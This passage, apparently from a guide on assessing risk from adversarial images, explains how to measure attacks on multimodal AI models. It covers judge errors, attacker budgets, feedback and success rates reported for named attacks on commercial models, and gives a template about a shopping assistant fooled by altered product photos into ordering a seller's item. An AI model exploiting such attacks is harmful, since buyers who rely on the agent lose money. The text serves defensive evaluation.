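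Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly scores 2% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it will report at least one false success in about 33% of sets of 20 failed attempts. People should therefore check the reported successes in any test of repeated attempts.

Account blocking lowers an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked. Blocking then reduces the chance of a success within 20 attempts from 64% to 33%, unless the attacker can open another account.

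### Errors in both directions

A published rate can be too high for one reason and too low for another:

| Makes the estimate too high | Makes the estimate too low |
|---|---|
| The surrogate shares an encoder with the victim, but a real attacker's would not | The evaluator tests only a weak attack |
| The budget is larger than the attacker could get away with | The evaluator allows one attempt, but the attacker can make many |
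| The scoring accepts loose matches | An average over victims hides the most vulnerable one |
| The attacker in the test knows things that a real one would not | The attacker in the test gets no feedback from the victim, but a real one would |

A measured rate can differ greatly from the risk for a deployed system. In the main test by Zhao and colleagues, AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60% of the time. An evaluator who tried only AttackVLM might have called the model safe. M-Attack averaged 62% over six commercial models, but its rate ranged from 24% on GPT-6 Luna to 95% on Grok 4.7.

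Suya and colleagues make a related criticism of evaluations that report only an overall success rate and ignore how success varies between images and tasks. They also found that some attacks did better when the comparison limited running time instead of the number of rounds. Time is the more realistic limit for most attackers.

How much feedback an attacker gets depends on the product. Anyone can upload a picture to a public chatbot, read the answer and try again. A seller whose photo goes to other people's shopping agents may never find out how the agents interpreted it. A pure transfer rate fits the seller's case better. Assessing the chatbot also requires a test in which the attacker can query it.

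The two kinds of error won't necessarily cancel out. Reporting at least two rates is safer: one for the attacker the company expects, and one for a more capable attacker with better surrogates, more attempts and whatever feedback the product gives. If the second rate would be unacceptable, the company has to decide how confident it is that such an attacker won't appear.

### A template for a risk statement

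The example describes an invented shopping assistant:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product version, exact model identifier, settings, and the steps included in the test | Assistant 3.2 with upload compression and a price check, on a named model with low reasoning effort |
| Date | When the queries took place | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge, budget, attempts and feedback | A seller with open surrogates, a budget of 8/255, one upload per product and no feedback |
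| Outcome | The event counted as harm | The assistant orders the seller's item although a cheaper one meets the request |
| Rate and interval | Successes, images tested, 95% interval and null control | 48 of 400 altered images, or 12% (9–16%); 8 of 400 unaltered images, or 2% (1–4%) |

The statement would read: "Between 2 and 6 November 2026, a simulated seller altered 400 product photos by up to 8/255, using open surrogate models, with one upload per product and no feedback. Assistant 3.2, with compression and its price check switched on, ordered the seller's item instead of a cheaper suitable one in 12% of cases (95% interval 9–16%), compared with 2% (1–4%) for unaltered photos. This result does not cover repeated uploads or later versions of the model."
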